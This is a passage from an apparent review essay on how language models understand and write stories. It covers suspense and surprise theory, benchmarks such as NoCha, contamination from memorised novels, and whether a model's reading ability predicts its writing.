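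The patterns seem to be much of the problem. When the expert used them too, her judgements also spread over more genres. Without the patterns, Claude agreed with her fairly well. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the patterns mostly capture what these stories have in common, especially a final confrontation, a return and closure. The study used only one expert. It also included no unsuccessful novellas, so even a pattern that fitted all 35 novellas might fit rejected manuscripts just as well.

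## Suspense, curiosity and surprise

A story about a tired district attorney who drives home from work and goes indoors has no plot holes, but hardly anyone would want to read it. It lacks tellability, which is what narratologists call the quality that makes events worth telling. Events usually become tellable by departing from what people expect of an ordinary day, so tellability depends on the audience and the occasion. Ana's family would want to hear about the burned clock, but a stranger on a train might need a better reason to listen, such as a confession in the letter.

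Even tellable events can make a dull story if readers learn about them at the wrong time. The narratologist Meir Sternberg traced readers' interest in narrative to three effects of withholding information. Readers feel suspense when they don't know what will happen, and curiosity when they notice that information about earlier events is missing. They feel surprise when they discover a gap they hadn't noticed.

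### One story in three orders

Brewer and Lichtenstein (1982), in *Stories Are to Entertain*, developed a psychological version of this idea, called structural-affect theory. A writer can produce any of the three feelings from the same events by choosing what to tell readers and when. Here are three tellings of Ana's story, with a confession from Tom added as an outcome:

| Feeling | What the writer does | Ana's story |
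|---|---|---|
| Suspense | Puts an event with important possible consequences early and the outcome late | On Monday Ana hides a letter in the clock and leaves for the coast. On Tuesday Tom burns the clock. On Friday she comes home and asks where it is. He tells her. |
| Curiosity | Leaves out an important event but lets readers notice the gap | On Friday Ana comes home from the coast to an empty shelf. She hid a letter in the clock on Monday, and now the clock is gone. Tom admits that he burned it on Tuesday. |
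| Surprise | Leaves out an important early event, hides the gap, then reveals the event | On Tuesday Tom burns an old clock. On Friday his sister Ana comes home from the coast and asks where it is. He tells her. She had hidden a letter in it on Monday. |

The suspense version tells the events in order. Readers know about the fire before Ana does and wait to see what happens when she asks. In the surprise version, the last sentence changes what the fire meant.

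The theory predicts that readers will enjoy a story more if it produces one of these feelings and then resolves it. In a 1981 experiment, Brewer and Lichtenstein tested this with versions of a story about the district attorney, Sam Levine. In the main version, a man starts a ten-minute timer on a bomb in Sam's car as Sam sets off on a twenty-minute drive. Sam takes a shortcut, stops to remove a rock from a wheel, and goes indoors before the car explodes. The summary *Brewer & Lichtenstein (1981)* (2007) gives these average ratings, where higher is better:

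| Version | Liking | Is it a story? |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb mentioned at the start | 4.85 | 5.05 |
| Bomb mentioned only after the explosion | 4.30 | 4.30 |
| Explosion described on the first page | 3.65 | 4.50 |
| Last page missing | 3.85 | 2.75 |
| No bomb | 2.15 | 2.45 |

Revealing the explosion on the first page lowered liking by 1.2 points, although the events were the same. That version still scored 1.5 points above the uneventful drive, so the bomb itself seems to have mattered at least as much as when readers learned its outcome. The version without a last page points to a weakness in Ana's original three sentences, which stop at her question, before any outcome. Readers might reasonably doubt that they are a complete story.

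Suspense doesn't require anyone to have a plan. In another of Brewer and Lichtenstein's texts, a tank of nerve gas explodes and a cloud rolls downhill toward a sleeping village. Most readers called this a story, although it has none of the goals or attempts that story grammars describe.

Brewer and Lichtenstein apply the theory only to narratives whose main purpose is to entertain. In their sample of published fiction, almost all the narratives from popular magazines such as *Alfred Hitchcock's Mystery Magazine* produced the predicted feelings, but almost none of those by avant-garde writers such as Alain Robbe-Grillet did. An evaluator who marks a story down for low suspense therefore assumes that the story should entertain in this way.

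### Suspense and surprise as changes in belief

The economists Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, gave two of the three feelings a mathematical definition, which they apply to tennis matches and elections as well as mystery novels. The audience has a probability for each possible outcome and updates it as information arrives. Surprise is the size of the last change in these probabilities, and suspense is the expected size of the next one. In the simplest version:

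surprise = √(sum over outcomes of (probability now − probability before)²)

suspense = √(expected sum over outcomes of (probability next − probability now)²)

Suppose that a reader knows about the fire and wonders whether Ana will learn the truth. When she asks about the clock, the reader puts the chance at 50%. The reader also expects Tom's reaction to move it to either 90% or 10%, with equal probability. Tom glances at the fireplace, and the next sentence settles the matter:

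| Moment | Chance that Ana learns the truth | Surprise | Suspense about what comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana asks where the clock is | 50% | – | 0.57 |
| Tom glances at the fireplace | 90% | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Ending A: he confesses | 100% | 0.14 | 0 |
| Ending B: he says he sold it, and she believes him | 0% | 1.27 | 0 |

The 0.42 comes from a 90% chance of a change of 0.1 and a 10% chance of a change of 0.9. The expected squared change is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. The probability that she doesn't learn the truth changes by the same amount, so the two together give 0.18, and the square root of that is 0.42.

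The successful lie is nine times as surprising as the confession, but a writer can't choose it every time. In the model, readers' probabilities are right on average, so Tom has to confess in nine out of ten stories that reach this point. Ely and colleagues imagine a mystery writer, Mrs. X, who always overturns her clues in the last chapter. Her readers would learn to ignore the clues, and the twists would stop surprising them. Anyone who asks a language model for a twist in every story may run into the same problem.

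Ely and colleagues also worked out how to reveal an outcome for the most suspense or the most surprise. A writer creates the most suspense by keeping its level constant and saving the answer for the end, with reversals that become larger and less likely as the story goes on. Over many steps, a writer creates the most surprise by changing readers' beliefs a little at a time, which sometimes makes the answer clear early. Revealing everything at once produces the least suspense and surprise.

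The definition of suspense has some experimental support. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) found that the definition helped explain how people felt during a game based on blackjack. Unlike fiction, though, blackjack has known odds and no characters.

The model's largest omission is how much readers care about the characters. If the probabilities are the same, the formula assigns equal suspense to whether Ana learns about her letter and whether a neighbour remembers to put the bins out. Ely and colleagues recognize that an audience with no stake in the outcome will feel little suspense, and they let some outcomes carry more weight than others. But the weights have to come from outside the model, and they may matter as much as the probabilities. In *Story Structure and Reader Affect in American and Hungarian Short Stories*, suspense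 and empathy were the best predictors of how much readers liked a story.

Rereading is also a problem for the model. Someone who already knows that Tom confesses gives the confession a probability of 100% from the first line, so the formula predicts no suspense. Yet many people feel tense when rereading a book they know well, which philosophers call the paradox of suspense. Some think that rereaders imagine not knowing the ending. Others think that suspense doesn't require uncertainty, only that readers want to help a character and can't.

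Even the claim that spoilers do harm is disputed. Christenfeld and Leavitt reported in 2011 that readers preferred stories with spoilers. Ely and colleagues reply that this happened only when the researchers announced the spoiler instead of working it into the text, so readers may have been responding to what they thought the researchers wanted.

### Endings by people and by models

Bissell, Paulin and Piper (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Evaluating Narrative Surprise in Large Language Models*, took 30 amateur mysteries from the website Reedsy and cut each one off just before its solution. GPT-4o and the much smaller Phi-3 then wrote new endings, with instructions to include a surprising twist. GPT-4o wrote one ending per story without examples and one after seeing two sample mysteries. Four students with experience in literary studies picked the most and least surprising ending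 for each story:

| Ending by | "Most surprising" votes | "Least surprising" votes |
|---|---|---|
| Human author | 58 | 15 |
| GPT-4o with examples | 34 | 8 |
| GPT-4o without examples | 24 | 10 |
| Phi-3 | 4 | 87 |

A human ending was twice as likely as a GPT-4o ending to win a student's vote. The study's figure of 2.94 is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of probabilities. Human endings also got more "least surprising" votes than either set of GPT-4o endings, so the amateur authors were better on average but less consistent.

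The students also rated each ending from 1 to 5 on six criteria, and four of the criteria predicted which endings they voted most surprising. Each extra point for revealing what caused the mystery raised the odds of a vote by 42%, and each point for making sense in hindsight by 33%. Each point for predictability lowered the odds by 39%, and each point for a happier outcome by 23%. The same students gave the ratings and the votes, so a student who liked an ending may have rated it generously on everything.

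In one of the stories, a British agent learns that a double agent who always wore a red scarf has been murdered, then spots a red scarf in a colleague's car. In the human ending, the colleague works for the KGB and killed the double agent because she had defected. In GPT-4o's ending, the double agent is alive and has known the British agent all along. This ending is unexpected, but nothing earlier in the story prepares for it.

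The comparison favours the human writers, who could plant clues with their own solution in mind, while GPT-4o had to finish stories that someone else had started. Having other people write endings for the same openings would show how much of the gap comes from this advantage.

Machine fiction did better in an early study that used the Psychological Depth Scale of Harel-Canada and colleagues (2024), which covers empathy, engagement, emotion, authenticity and narrative complexity. Bissell and colleagues report that GPT-4 rivalled amateur writers from Reddit in that study, in stories that averaged 450 words. The two findings are compatible, because the scale doesn't score suspense or surprise separately and a very short story doesn't have to sustain either for long.

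Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, tested how long stories keep their endings uncertain. They used a language model, Qwen3-32B, as the reader. From a tenth of the way into a story, it makes 100 guesses at the ending after each sentence, and a smaller model counts how many fail to match what actually happens. This avoids asking a model how suspenseful a text is, which Sui and colleagues consider unreliable because of the results in Matlin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Do Language Models Agree with Humans Perceptions of Suspense in Stories?* Here are the shares of wrong guesses:

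| Stories | Whole story | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 77% | 61% |
| Amateur, curated | 69% | 31% |
| Amateur, uncurated | 66% | 38% |
| Ten leading models | 63% | 22% |

EQ-Bench, a popular creative-writing benchmark, ranks these stories very differently. Its model judge scores stories on 22 criteria, none of which is tension. It gave the *New Yorker* stories 78.6 out of 100 and GPT-5.2's stories 83.8.

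The new measure may also be biased, because Qwen is a language model and may be better at guessing how other language models end their stories than how people end theirs. Having people guess the endings could settle this. Sui and colleagues did have five experts rate the tension in six stories, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the share of Qwen's guesses that were wrong. With only six stories, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. All six were also machine-written, so the ratings don't test the comparison with *The New Yorker*.

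Sui and colleagues acknowledge that unpredictability isn't the same as tension, because a story can also be hard to predict when it makes no sense. The reader survey in *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) allows for this by using its lowest surprise rating for both endings that were obvious from the start and endings that make no sense.

### Surprising and yet inevitable

Critics often say that a good ending should surprise readers and then seem inevitable. Elkins (2026), in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, uses this idea to explain what the essay calls the "AI-Fiction Paradox": developers train models on thousands of novels, but the models still write weak long fiction. The central argument goes roughly like this:

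1. In good fiction, events feel surprising when they happen and inevitable afterwards.
2. To achieve this, a writer has to include details whose importance emerges only later, such as a casual dinner guest who turns out to be the killer. Nobody can fully judge the result until the story is complete.
3. A model that writes in one pass commits to each sentence before writing the next and doesn't go back to change it.
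4. One-pass generation is therefore badly suited to fiction, especially long fiction.

The demand for both surprise and inevitability seems contradictory, because an ending that follows from the clues should be predictable. In *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2025) prove that the two do conflict for any single way of reading, since a reader who draws every conclusion the clues support can't also be badly misled. More exactly, the sum of how far a reader is misled and how much the clues reveal to an ideal reader can't exceed the gap in understanding between those two readers.

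A story can still have both qualities if readers miss something the first time and see it in hindsight. In Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, the murderer is the doctor who narrates the book. His account contains the clues, including a moved chair that had hidden a dictaphone, but most readers trust him because he is telling the story.

Wagner and colleagues measure this quality, which they call fair play, by having readers name the culprit at several points in a story. The score is how much more often human readers are right than a simulated gullible reader that takes every clue at face value. It averaged 0.33 for Christie's Poirot stories, 0.13 for model-written stories and 0.07 for Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, though readers covered only five or six stories by each author.

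The low score for Holmes is evidence against requiring fair play in all good fiction. Readers rated the Christie and Conan Doyle stories well above the machine-written ones for coherence, fairness and enjoyment. Readers in the bomb experiment also liked the version that revealed the bomb at the start at least as much as the one that hid it.

Elkins recognizes that some endings aren't surprising. Readers of a romance know that the couple will end up together, but not how two such unsuitable people will manage it. This is a sensible defence, but it makes the first premise harder to test, since nearly every story leaves something uncertain.

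The inevitability of an ending is also hard to measure, because readers who know the ending may feel that they could have predicted it even if the clues never supported it. Evaluators should therefore ask readers to guess the ending before they reach it, as well as ask for their opinions afterwards.

Still, the ratings partly support Elkins. Surprise was the only quality on which the famous authors and the models didn't clearly differ, which suggests that the models could surprise readers but had trouble making the surprise fit. In four of GPT-4o's ten stories, even a reader who knew exactly how the model writes would have had no real advantage over the gullible reader. These models are now old, and the study found no steady improvement from weaker models to stronger ones.

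The premise about one-pass writing needs more qualification. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that a Claude model writing a rhyming couplet chose possible rhymes before it began the line. When they replaced the planned word, the model wrote a different line that led to the new word. Elkins accepts this as real planning but notes that it covers a line or two of verse, not a chapter.

A model can also plan further ahead by writing the plan down. Sui and colleagues had models adapt seven key scenes from a published story to a new idea, note what each scene should reveal and withhold, and then write the story from this plan. In the last fifth of the stories, the share of wrong guesses rose from 14% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 33% to 44% for GPT-5.2. It isn't clear how much the plan contributed, because the final prompt also included an instruction to sustain tension.

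Planning helped less in the other studies. Bissell and colleagues had models analyse the characters and brainstorm twists before writing an ending, and saw no improvement. That may be because the clues were already written and the models couldn't change them. Wagner and colleagues found that extended reasoning modestly improved fair play for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

None of these experiments had a model go back and revise its early scenes to suit the ending, as many novelists do. Elkins agrees that outlines and revision can help, and adds that claims about what a model can't do may reflect how people have used it. The argument therefore identifies a weakness of writing in one pass, but doesn't show that language models can't write such endings.

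Researchers could directly test Elkins's claim about what one-pass writing lacks by having the same model write mysteries in one pass, from a plan, and with a final revision of the early chapters. Readers would name the culprit just before the solution is revealed, then rate how well the clues fit the solution. If Elkins is right, revision should make the clues fit better without making the culprit easier to guess.

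## What tests of story understanding cover, and questions with several right answers

A model that can find planted plot holes may still be unable to tell who narrates a story or how much time passes in it. Measuring how much of narrative the existing tests cover requires a list of what there is to understand, and the fifty questions that Hamilton and colleagues wrote can serve as one. Each question defines a task, and 28 of the tasks concern the story itself, eight its discourse, eight its narration and six its situatedness.

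Each task has three labels. *Scale* is whether the question concerns one point in the text (local) or the whole of it (global). *Mode* is the form of the answer, which can be a single value (discrete), a series of values over the course of the story (progressive) or a description in words (holistic). *Variance* is how much readers' answers should differ, and it matters most for scoring:

| Variance | Tasks | Sample question | Answer for Ana's story |
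|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic: one right answer | 20 | How much time has passed? | Monday to Friday |
| Consensus: most answers cluster together | 11 | What is the genre? | Most readers would probably say realistic fiction |
| Perspectival: competent readers may rightly differ | 19 | Why is the character doing this right now? | Tom may have burned the clock out of spite, for warmth or because it was broken |

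Some of the labels are debatable. Focalization, for example, is labeled deterministic, although the trained annotators in *Says Who?* often disagreed about it. A test that followed this label would mark some defensible answers wrong.

### How much the benchmarks cover

Hamilton and colleagues found 78 relevant benchmarks from the past twelve years. Half of them (39) had no available data, some because the texts were in copyright and others because the links were dead.

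Hamilton and colleagues scored how well each of the other 39 benchmarks fits the list by counting the labels on which it differs from the matching task. Finding the moral of a story, for example, is a global, holistic and perspectival task. MORABLES, a test on fables, is also global and holistic, but it is not perspectival because each of its questions has one right answer, so its distance from the task is 1. Ten benchmarks had a distance of 0, fourteen had a distance of 1 and ten had a distance of 2. They dropped the five that differed on all three labels.

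They estimate that existing benchmarks cover about 27% of their taxonomy well. Events and style have no benchmark. Perspective has two, both about dialogue, and revelation (suspense, curiosity and surprise) has one.

The paper gives no formula for the 27%, and 27% of fifty tasks is not a whole number. In its list of matches, the ten exact matches cover seven tasks, or 14%, because four of them test the same task. Counting every match within a distance of 2 gives 19 tasks, or 38%.

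The distance also measures only a test's form, not its subject matter. REASONS exactly matches the task of identifying a text's author, but it tests attribution in scientific literature. ConflictBank, the only benchmark for revelation, tests how models handle conflicting knowledge, which has little to do with suspense in a novel. The matches therefore probably overstate the coverage of actual stories.

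Any such percentage also depends on how the list divides the subject. Duration counts as three tasks and genre as one, so a gap in duration counts three times as much as a gap in genre. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how much each category matters for understanding a story. They also argue that researchers overemphasize the story level, which accounts for 22 of the 34 benchmarks they kept. But that level also accounts for more than half of the tasks on their own list. The shortage is clearer at the level of narration, which has two benchmarks for eight tasks.

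Nearly all the available benchmarks accept only one right answer, but 30 of the 50 tasks call for some variation in answers. Only four of the 39 benchmarks cover more than one language.

Liu and colleagues surveyed research papers instead of benchmarks and found a similar gap. Of their 68 papers, 60 deal with fabula, 26 with situatedness and only 14 with narration. All 68 count as discourse, because every system has to work from a text. They put focalization under discourse rather than narration, which may explain part of the gap.

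Forty-one of the papers are about understanding stories, 14 are about generating them and 13 are about both. Only three of the papers on narration involve generation. Liu and colleagues also report that researchers train models for understanding much more than for generation, which they suggest is because a correct annotation is easier to define than a good story. They count 18 papers that train models for understanding and 6 that train them for generation, but this is weak evidence because the shares are nearly equal, at 44% of the papers on understanding and 43% of those on generation. Better evidence is that in four of the six generation papers, training is only one component of a larger system.

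### One benchmark or many?

Liu and colleagues advise against a single benchmark of narrative quality for two main reasons. A story works on several levels at once, and no single reference text can capture them all. Scholars of narrative also disagree about what makes a story good, and a single score would hide the disagreement without settling it.

One argument for a common benchmark is that separate ones cause confusion. Some studies find that models write worse stories than people, while others find that they write about as well. Liu and colleagues attribute this conflict to inconsistent measures and task definitions. Hamilton and colleagues add that a shared framework would show where tests are missing and keep researchers from duplicating work.

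They also built software that runs seven well-matched benchmarks on any model, and they tried it on three small models. The middle column shows their published averages. The last column shows averages recalculated from the same scores so that each aspect of narrative counts once.

| Model | Average of seven benchmarks | Average of five aspects |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 37.3 | 31.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.5 | 28.8 |
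| GPT-OSS 20B | 26.5 | 34.4 |

The published average weights seven benchmarks equally, and three of them test the order of events. When those three count as one, GPT-OSS moves from last place to first. It scored 100% on emotions and 0% on character attributes, and scores that extreme may reflect answer formatting more than story understanding.

A shared set of tests would still make studies easier to compare. Its scores could be reported separately rather than as a single total, so that a reader who sees the 100% and the 0% side by side at least has reason to be suspicious.

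### Comparing a model with ten readers

Perspectival questions need a different kind of scoring. Suppose eleven people read Ana's story and explain why Tom burned the clock. One answers that he wanted to destroy the letter. The story rules this out, because Tom doesn't know about the letter, so we drop that answer and keep the other ten. We then ask three models the same question ten times each:

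| Answer | Readers | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He thought it was worthless | 5 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| He was angry with Ana | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| He needed fuel for the fire | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| He wanted to destroy the letter | – | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| *Share matching the most common answer* | | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| *Share matching any reader* | | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| *Overlap with the readers* | | 50% | 90% | 50% |

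To find the overlap, take the smaller of the two shares for each answer and add them up:

overlap = sum over answers of min(share of readers, share of the model's answers)

For Model B, this is 40% + 30% + 20% = 90%.

If only the most common answer counts as right, Model B comes last, although its answers are the most like the readers'. Scoring by overlap corrects this, but it gives the same score to Model A, which always gives a reasonable answer, and Model C, which contradicts the story half the time. An evaluator should therefore report both how often a model's answers contradict the text and how closely their distribution matches that of readers' answers.

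Ten readers are also too few to distinguish models with similar scores. If readers in general split 50%, 30% and 20% over these three motives, two random groups of ten would overlap by only about 76% on average. Model B's 90% is as close a match as one could reasonably expect, and a model with 80% might be just as good.

Whether a model should vary its answers depends on its task. A model that predicts how an audience will respond should reproduce the audience's range of views. A model that acts as a single critic can reasonably give the same interpretation every time, as a human critic would, and that interpretation should be judged by whether the text supports it.

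Someone also has to sort the free answers into groups, and the overlap depends on how they do it. For example, "he hated the ticking" could go with anger, with worthlessness or on its own.

In *Using Large Language Models for Understanding Narrative Discourse*, Piper and Bagga (2024) had three trained students and several models rate passages from 0 to 2 for features such as dialogue, conflict and concrete detail. All three students agreed on only 43% of the 150 ratings. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.79 when the majority rating counted as right and 0.95 when any student's rating did.

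Accepting any student's rating as correct is generous. When the students disagree, at least two of the three possible ratings are right, so random guessing would succeed at least two-thirds of the time. The students disagreed on every passage they rated for concrete detail, the feature on which GPT-4's score rose from 0.42 to 0.89. Each feature also had only ten passages.

### People and GPT-4 on what counts as a story

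Readers can even disagree about whether a text is a story. Mire, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Variability of Narrative Perceptions of Social Media Texts*, studied how crowd workers and GPT-4 judge this without a set definition. According to Liu and colleagues, the crowd workers relied mainly on events, characters and plot, but also on their experience of reading, including whether the text seemed cohesive or felt like a story. GPT-4 was less likely than the crowd workers to label texts about abstract actions, such as habits and processes, as stories.

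"Ana hid her letters in the clock every winter" describes a habit. Under the definition Hamilton and colleagues use, a narrative needs someone who does something, somewhere, at some time and for some reason, though a text can leave these implied. The sentence about Ana could count as a narrative or not under that definition, so GPT-4's stricter view isn't clearly a mistake. But if researchers used GPT-4 to pick the stories out of a million social media posts, their collection would contain too few accounts of how people usually live, at least by the crowd workers' standard.

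Mire and colleagues asked GPT-4 each question in five wordings and kept the majority answer. This makes the model's labels more stable, but it also removes the variation in its answers that an overlap score would compare with the variation in people's answers.

### Books the model may already know

A model could answer many questions about *Pride and Prejudice* without using the copy in its prompt, because the novel and much of the writing about it are almost certainly in its training data. A high score might then reflect memory of what critics have written.

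Changing the names in a novel doesn't reliably stop a model from recognizing it. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from another benchmark's novels, in which the main names had been replaced. The model recognized the original novels and identified the changes.

A more direct check is to ask models about a book without giving them its text. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarize 150 out-of-copyright novels, sometimes with the full text and sometimes with only the title and author. They then scored the overlap in word sequences between these summaries and Wikipedia's on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 4.2 with the text and 3.6 without it, compared with 1.2 for Wikipedia summaries of two different novels.

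Hicke and colleagues conclude that the models weren't simply repeating Wikipedia, and the low scores support this. But a model can draw on a plot it learned in training without repeating anyone's wording. The small difference between 4.2 and 3.6 suggests that the models had already learned a good deal about the stories, although character names alone would produce some of the overlap.

Karpinska and colleagues avoided classics almost entirely in their own benchmark, NoCha, which has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, 63 of them novels from 2023 or 2024. They recruited people who had already read the books to write the pairs, each with a true claim and a false one about the same event or character. One pair is about *The Tainted Cup*, in which a character called Nusis examines what seems to be a key to a portal. The true claim is that she can't work out what type of portal it opens, and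 the false claim is that she can. She fails because the object is actually a cure for a poison.

In NoCha, a model receives the whole book and one claim at a time. The claims come in pairs, one true and one false, and the model gets credit only if it labels both correctly. Random guessing would score 25%, and labeling every claim true would score zero. *CLIPPER* (2025) uses the same scoring for machine-generated claims and describes NoCha's claims as much harder to verify.

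GPT-4o scored highest in the 2024 paper, with 55.8% of pairs correct, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 48.1%. Much stronger models have since replaced all three. The tested models did worse on speculative fiction with a lot of world-building, and their explanations were often inaccurate even when they labelled a claim correctly. Scoring by pairs reduces the number of lucky answers but doesn't eliminate them.

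The human figure of 97.4% is the share of single claims labelled correctly, so it isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's score on pairs. Other readers of six of the books labelled 152 claims, and 148 of their labels matched the intended ones. If those claims formed complete pairs and each of the four misses fell in a different pair, the readers would have got about 95% of pairs right, still far above GPT-4o.

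The protection that recent novels offer doesn't last, since by late 2026 a new model could have learned about a 2023 novel from reviews, summaries or the text itself. Karpinska and colleagues keep most of the data private and have committed to adding new books. Testing models on the claims without the books would also help, because it would reveal models that remember the novels and false claims that sound false even to a reader who hasn't seen the book, like the wrong endings in the Story Cloze Test.

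### Questions that need the whole book

Answering a question about a 100,000-word novel may require only one sentence from it. The extreme case is the "needle in a haystack" test, in which researchers plant an unrelated sentence in a long text and ask the model to find it. GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on a test of this kind and 40.2% on NoCha.

Karpinska and colleagues had annotators examine 121 of NoCha's pairs to find out how much of the book each one requires. One or two sentences were enough for 12.4% of the pairs, 39.7% needed a longer passage, and 47.9% required reasoning over the whole book. The models got 59.8% of pairs right when a sentence or two was enough and 41.6% when the pair required the whole book.

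The researchers also gave GPT-4o only the excerpts that shared the most words with each claim, averaging 285 words each. With five excerpts it got 28.2% of pairs right, barely above guessing, which means that few of the pairs can be solved from a handful of similar passages. With 50 excerpts, which never made up more than 39% of a book, it got 49.7%. On the pairs that allow a direct comparison, it got 51.0% with 50 excerpts and 58.2% with the whole book. Much of the test may therefore require far less than the full novel, even though the annotators judged that nearly half the pairs need all of it.

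Summarizing a whole book also tests understanding, since the summarizer has to decide what matters most. Hicke and colleagues matched each summary sentence to the chapters it describes and found that models' summaries concentrated more on the ends of novels than Wikipedia's did. They interpret this as a weakness in how models engage with long texts.

Hamilton and colleagues list plot summary as a perspectival task, but Hicke and colleagues had only one human summary for each novel. Those summaries came from Wikipedia, whose contributors follow a house style, while half of the models' prompts left out Wikipedia's style instructions. Ten independent human summaries of each book would show how much people differ in the chapters they emphasize, and whether the models fall outside that range.

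## Whether understanding stories predicts writing or judging them well

Reading tests have answer keys and fiction doesn't, so evaluators would save a lot of work if a model's reading scores also predicted how well it writes. The case for expecting this goes roughly as follows:

1. To write a sound story, a writer has to keep track of its events, what its characters know and the rules of its world.
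2. Tests of story understanding measure how well a model keeps track of these things.
3. A model's scores on the tests are therefore evidence of how sound its stories will be.

*The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) makes a similar inference. It says the low NoCha scores on claims that require knowledge of a whole book are consistent with its account of why models struggle with fiction, but acknowledges that NoCha doesn't test narrative causation directly.

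The first premise is most plausible for long, intricate stories. A model can stay consistent without tracking much if little happens or if the plot appears thousands of times in its training data. For example, it can put the preparations before a village festival without having to work out the order.

The second premise fails when models can pass a test by a shortcut, as they could with the Story Cloze Test. Even when a test has no shortcut, a question about a fact shows the model that the fact matters, and a model writing a story gets no such hint. Yang and colleagues found that models caught many more knowledge errors when the prompt mentioned what characters know. A reading test may therefore measure an ability that a model has but doesn't use when it writes.

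The conclusion also applies only to soundness. TALE-SPIN kept an updated list of everything true in its world, and it still wrote the story about the hungry bear.

### Does poor reading cause poor writing?

Tian and colleagues hypothesized that models write poor narratives because they understand narratives poorly. They tested how well five models understood stories and took the weak results as support. But GPT-4 was the only model whose stories they analysed, so the study can't show whether models that understand stories better also write better ones.

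Their results do allow a finer check. If poor reading caused GPT-4's odd pacing, it should have had the most trouble finding the turning points that it also misplaced in its own plots:

| Turning point | GPT-4 finds the exact sentence | People find it | Position in GPT-4's own plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 43.9% | 59.6% | Similar to human plots |
| Change of plans | 20.1% | 40.3% | Similar |
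| Point of no return | 13.8% | 37.0% | Similar |
| Major setback | 23.3% | 45.4% | Too early |
| Climax | 25.4% | 50.4% | Too early |

GPT-4 was worst at finding the point of no return in stories it read, but in its own stories it placed that point about where people do, so its reading problems don't match its writing problems. A preference for happy endings would explain its early climaxes at least as well as poor understanding would, since a happy ending needs room after the climax.

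West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed nearly the opposite of Tian and colleagues' hypothesis. Developers train models to reproduce expert-like text, so models may learn to produce such text without a matching ability to understand it. In people, they argue, basic understanding almost always comes first. With *g* for performance at generating and *u* for performance at understanding, they state the hypothesis for a task *t* as:

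*g*(human, *t*) = *g*(model, *t*) ⟹ *u*(human, *t*) − *u*(model, *t*) > ε

A person who writes as well as the model would understand better than the model does, by more than a reasonably large margin ε.

The study tested understanding in two ways. In the selective test, a model chooses the right answer from several candidates instead of writing one. In the interrogative test, it answers questions about text it has just written. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one design.

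The selective test compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. On ten of them, at least one model did better than people at generating answers but worse at choosing them. Both models showed this pattern on seven of those ten.

Generating an answer is easier than choosing one in one respect, because any acceptable answer counts as correct, while a multiple-choice question has one right option and sometimes very similar wrong ones. GPT-4 chose the right summary 100% of the time when the wrong options were easy to reject and 19% of the time when they were hard. People were consistently accurate on the same hard options, so the format can't explain the whole gap.

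The interrogative test is weaker evidence, because West and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that people could answer questions about their own writing. Conan Doyle, for example, might have struggled with a question about Watson's wound, which he placed in the shoulder in one book and the leg in another. None of the 13 datasets involves writing a complete story, and the models are now old. The results also don't show that writing is independent of understanding, because a model that understands less than an equally good human writer may still depend on the understanding it has.

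### The same models as readers and writers

In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024) had language models write short stories and had some of the same models rate stories from 1 to 5. Llama-7B failed at rating so often that they couldn't use its answers, while Beluga-13B's ratings agreed with people's better than any other model's did. Yet Llama-7B's stories were rated about as highly as Beluga's. Llama-7B's averaged 3.95 from Beluga and 3.83 from another model, Mistral-7B, while Beluga's averaged 3.84 from both.

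The worst judge wrote about as well as the best one. But models gave all of these ratings, and Llama-7B may have failed because it couldn't follow the instructions rather than because it misunderstood the stories.

A study with many more models could calculate the correlation between reading and writing scores, but a high correlation wouldn't show that one ability depends on the other. Larger models with more training tend to do better at most things. If general ability correlates at 0.9 with both reading and writing scores, those scores will correlate at 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) even if nothing else connects them. A low correlation would also be hard to interpret, because the tests could be unreliable or the models could all have similar scores.

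The correlation may be enough for someone who only wants to pick a promising model, but it could stop being useful once developers train models on the reading tests. The small Qwen model that learned to detect planted plot holes with 94% accuracy probably didn't get better at writing fiction.

A more informative test would compare reading and writing on the same fact. Researchers could have a model continue Ana's story for several chapters, then ask it separately what happened to the letter:

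| | The letter stays burned in the continuation | The letter reappears unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers that it burned | Correct in both tasks | The model could infer the fire's effect but didn't use it in writing |
| The model answers that it survived | The continuation may simply have avoided the letter | Wrong in both tasks |

With hundreds of such facts, researchers could check whether a model's writing errors concentrate on the facts it also gets wrong when reading. This would control for general ability, because every comparison is within one model.

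### Removing a model's narrative features

Another way to look for a connection is to disable part of a model and see whether its reading and writing both suffer. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, from October 2026, does this for narrativity. It rates a text from 1 to 5 on three dimensions and takes the average:

- **Agency:** how prominent the characters are and how continuously the text follows them
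- **Event sequencing:** how clearly and coherently the text organizes events in time
- **World building:** how vividly a reader can imagine the world

If Ana's three sentences got 4, 5 and 2, for example, their narrativity would be about 3.7.

The researchers looked for parts of three small models that were more active when the text had higher narrativity. The most useful parts were features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that a separate network has learned to pick out. The researchers kept features whose activity had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity. In Llama 3.1 8B, 1,211 features met this threshold, about 0.1% of the total.

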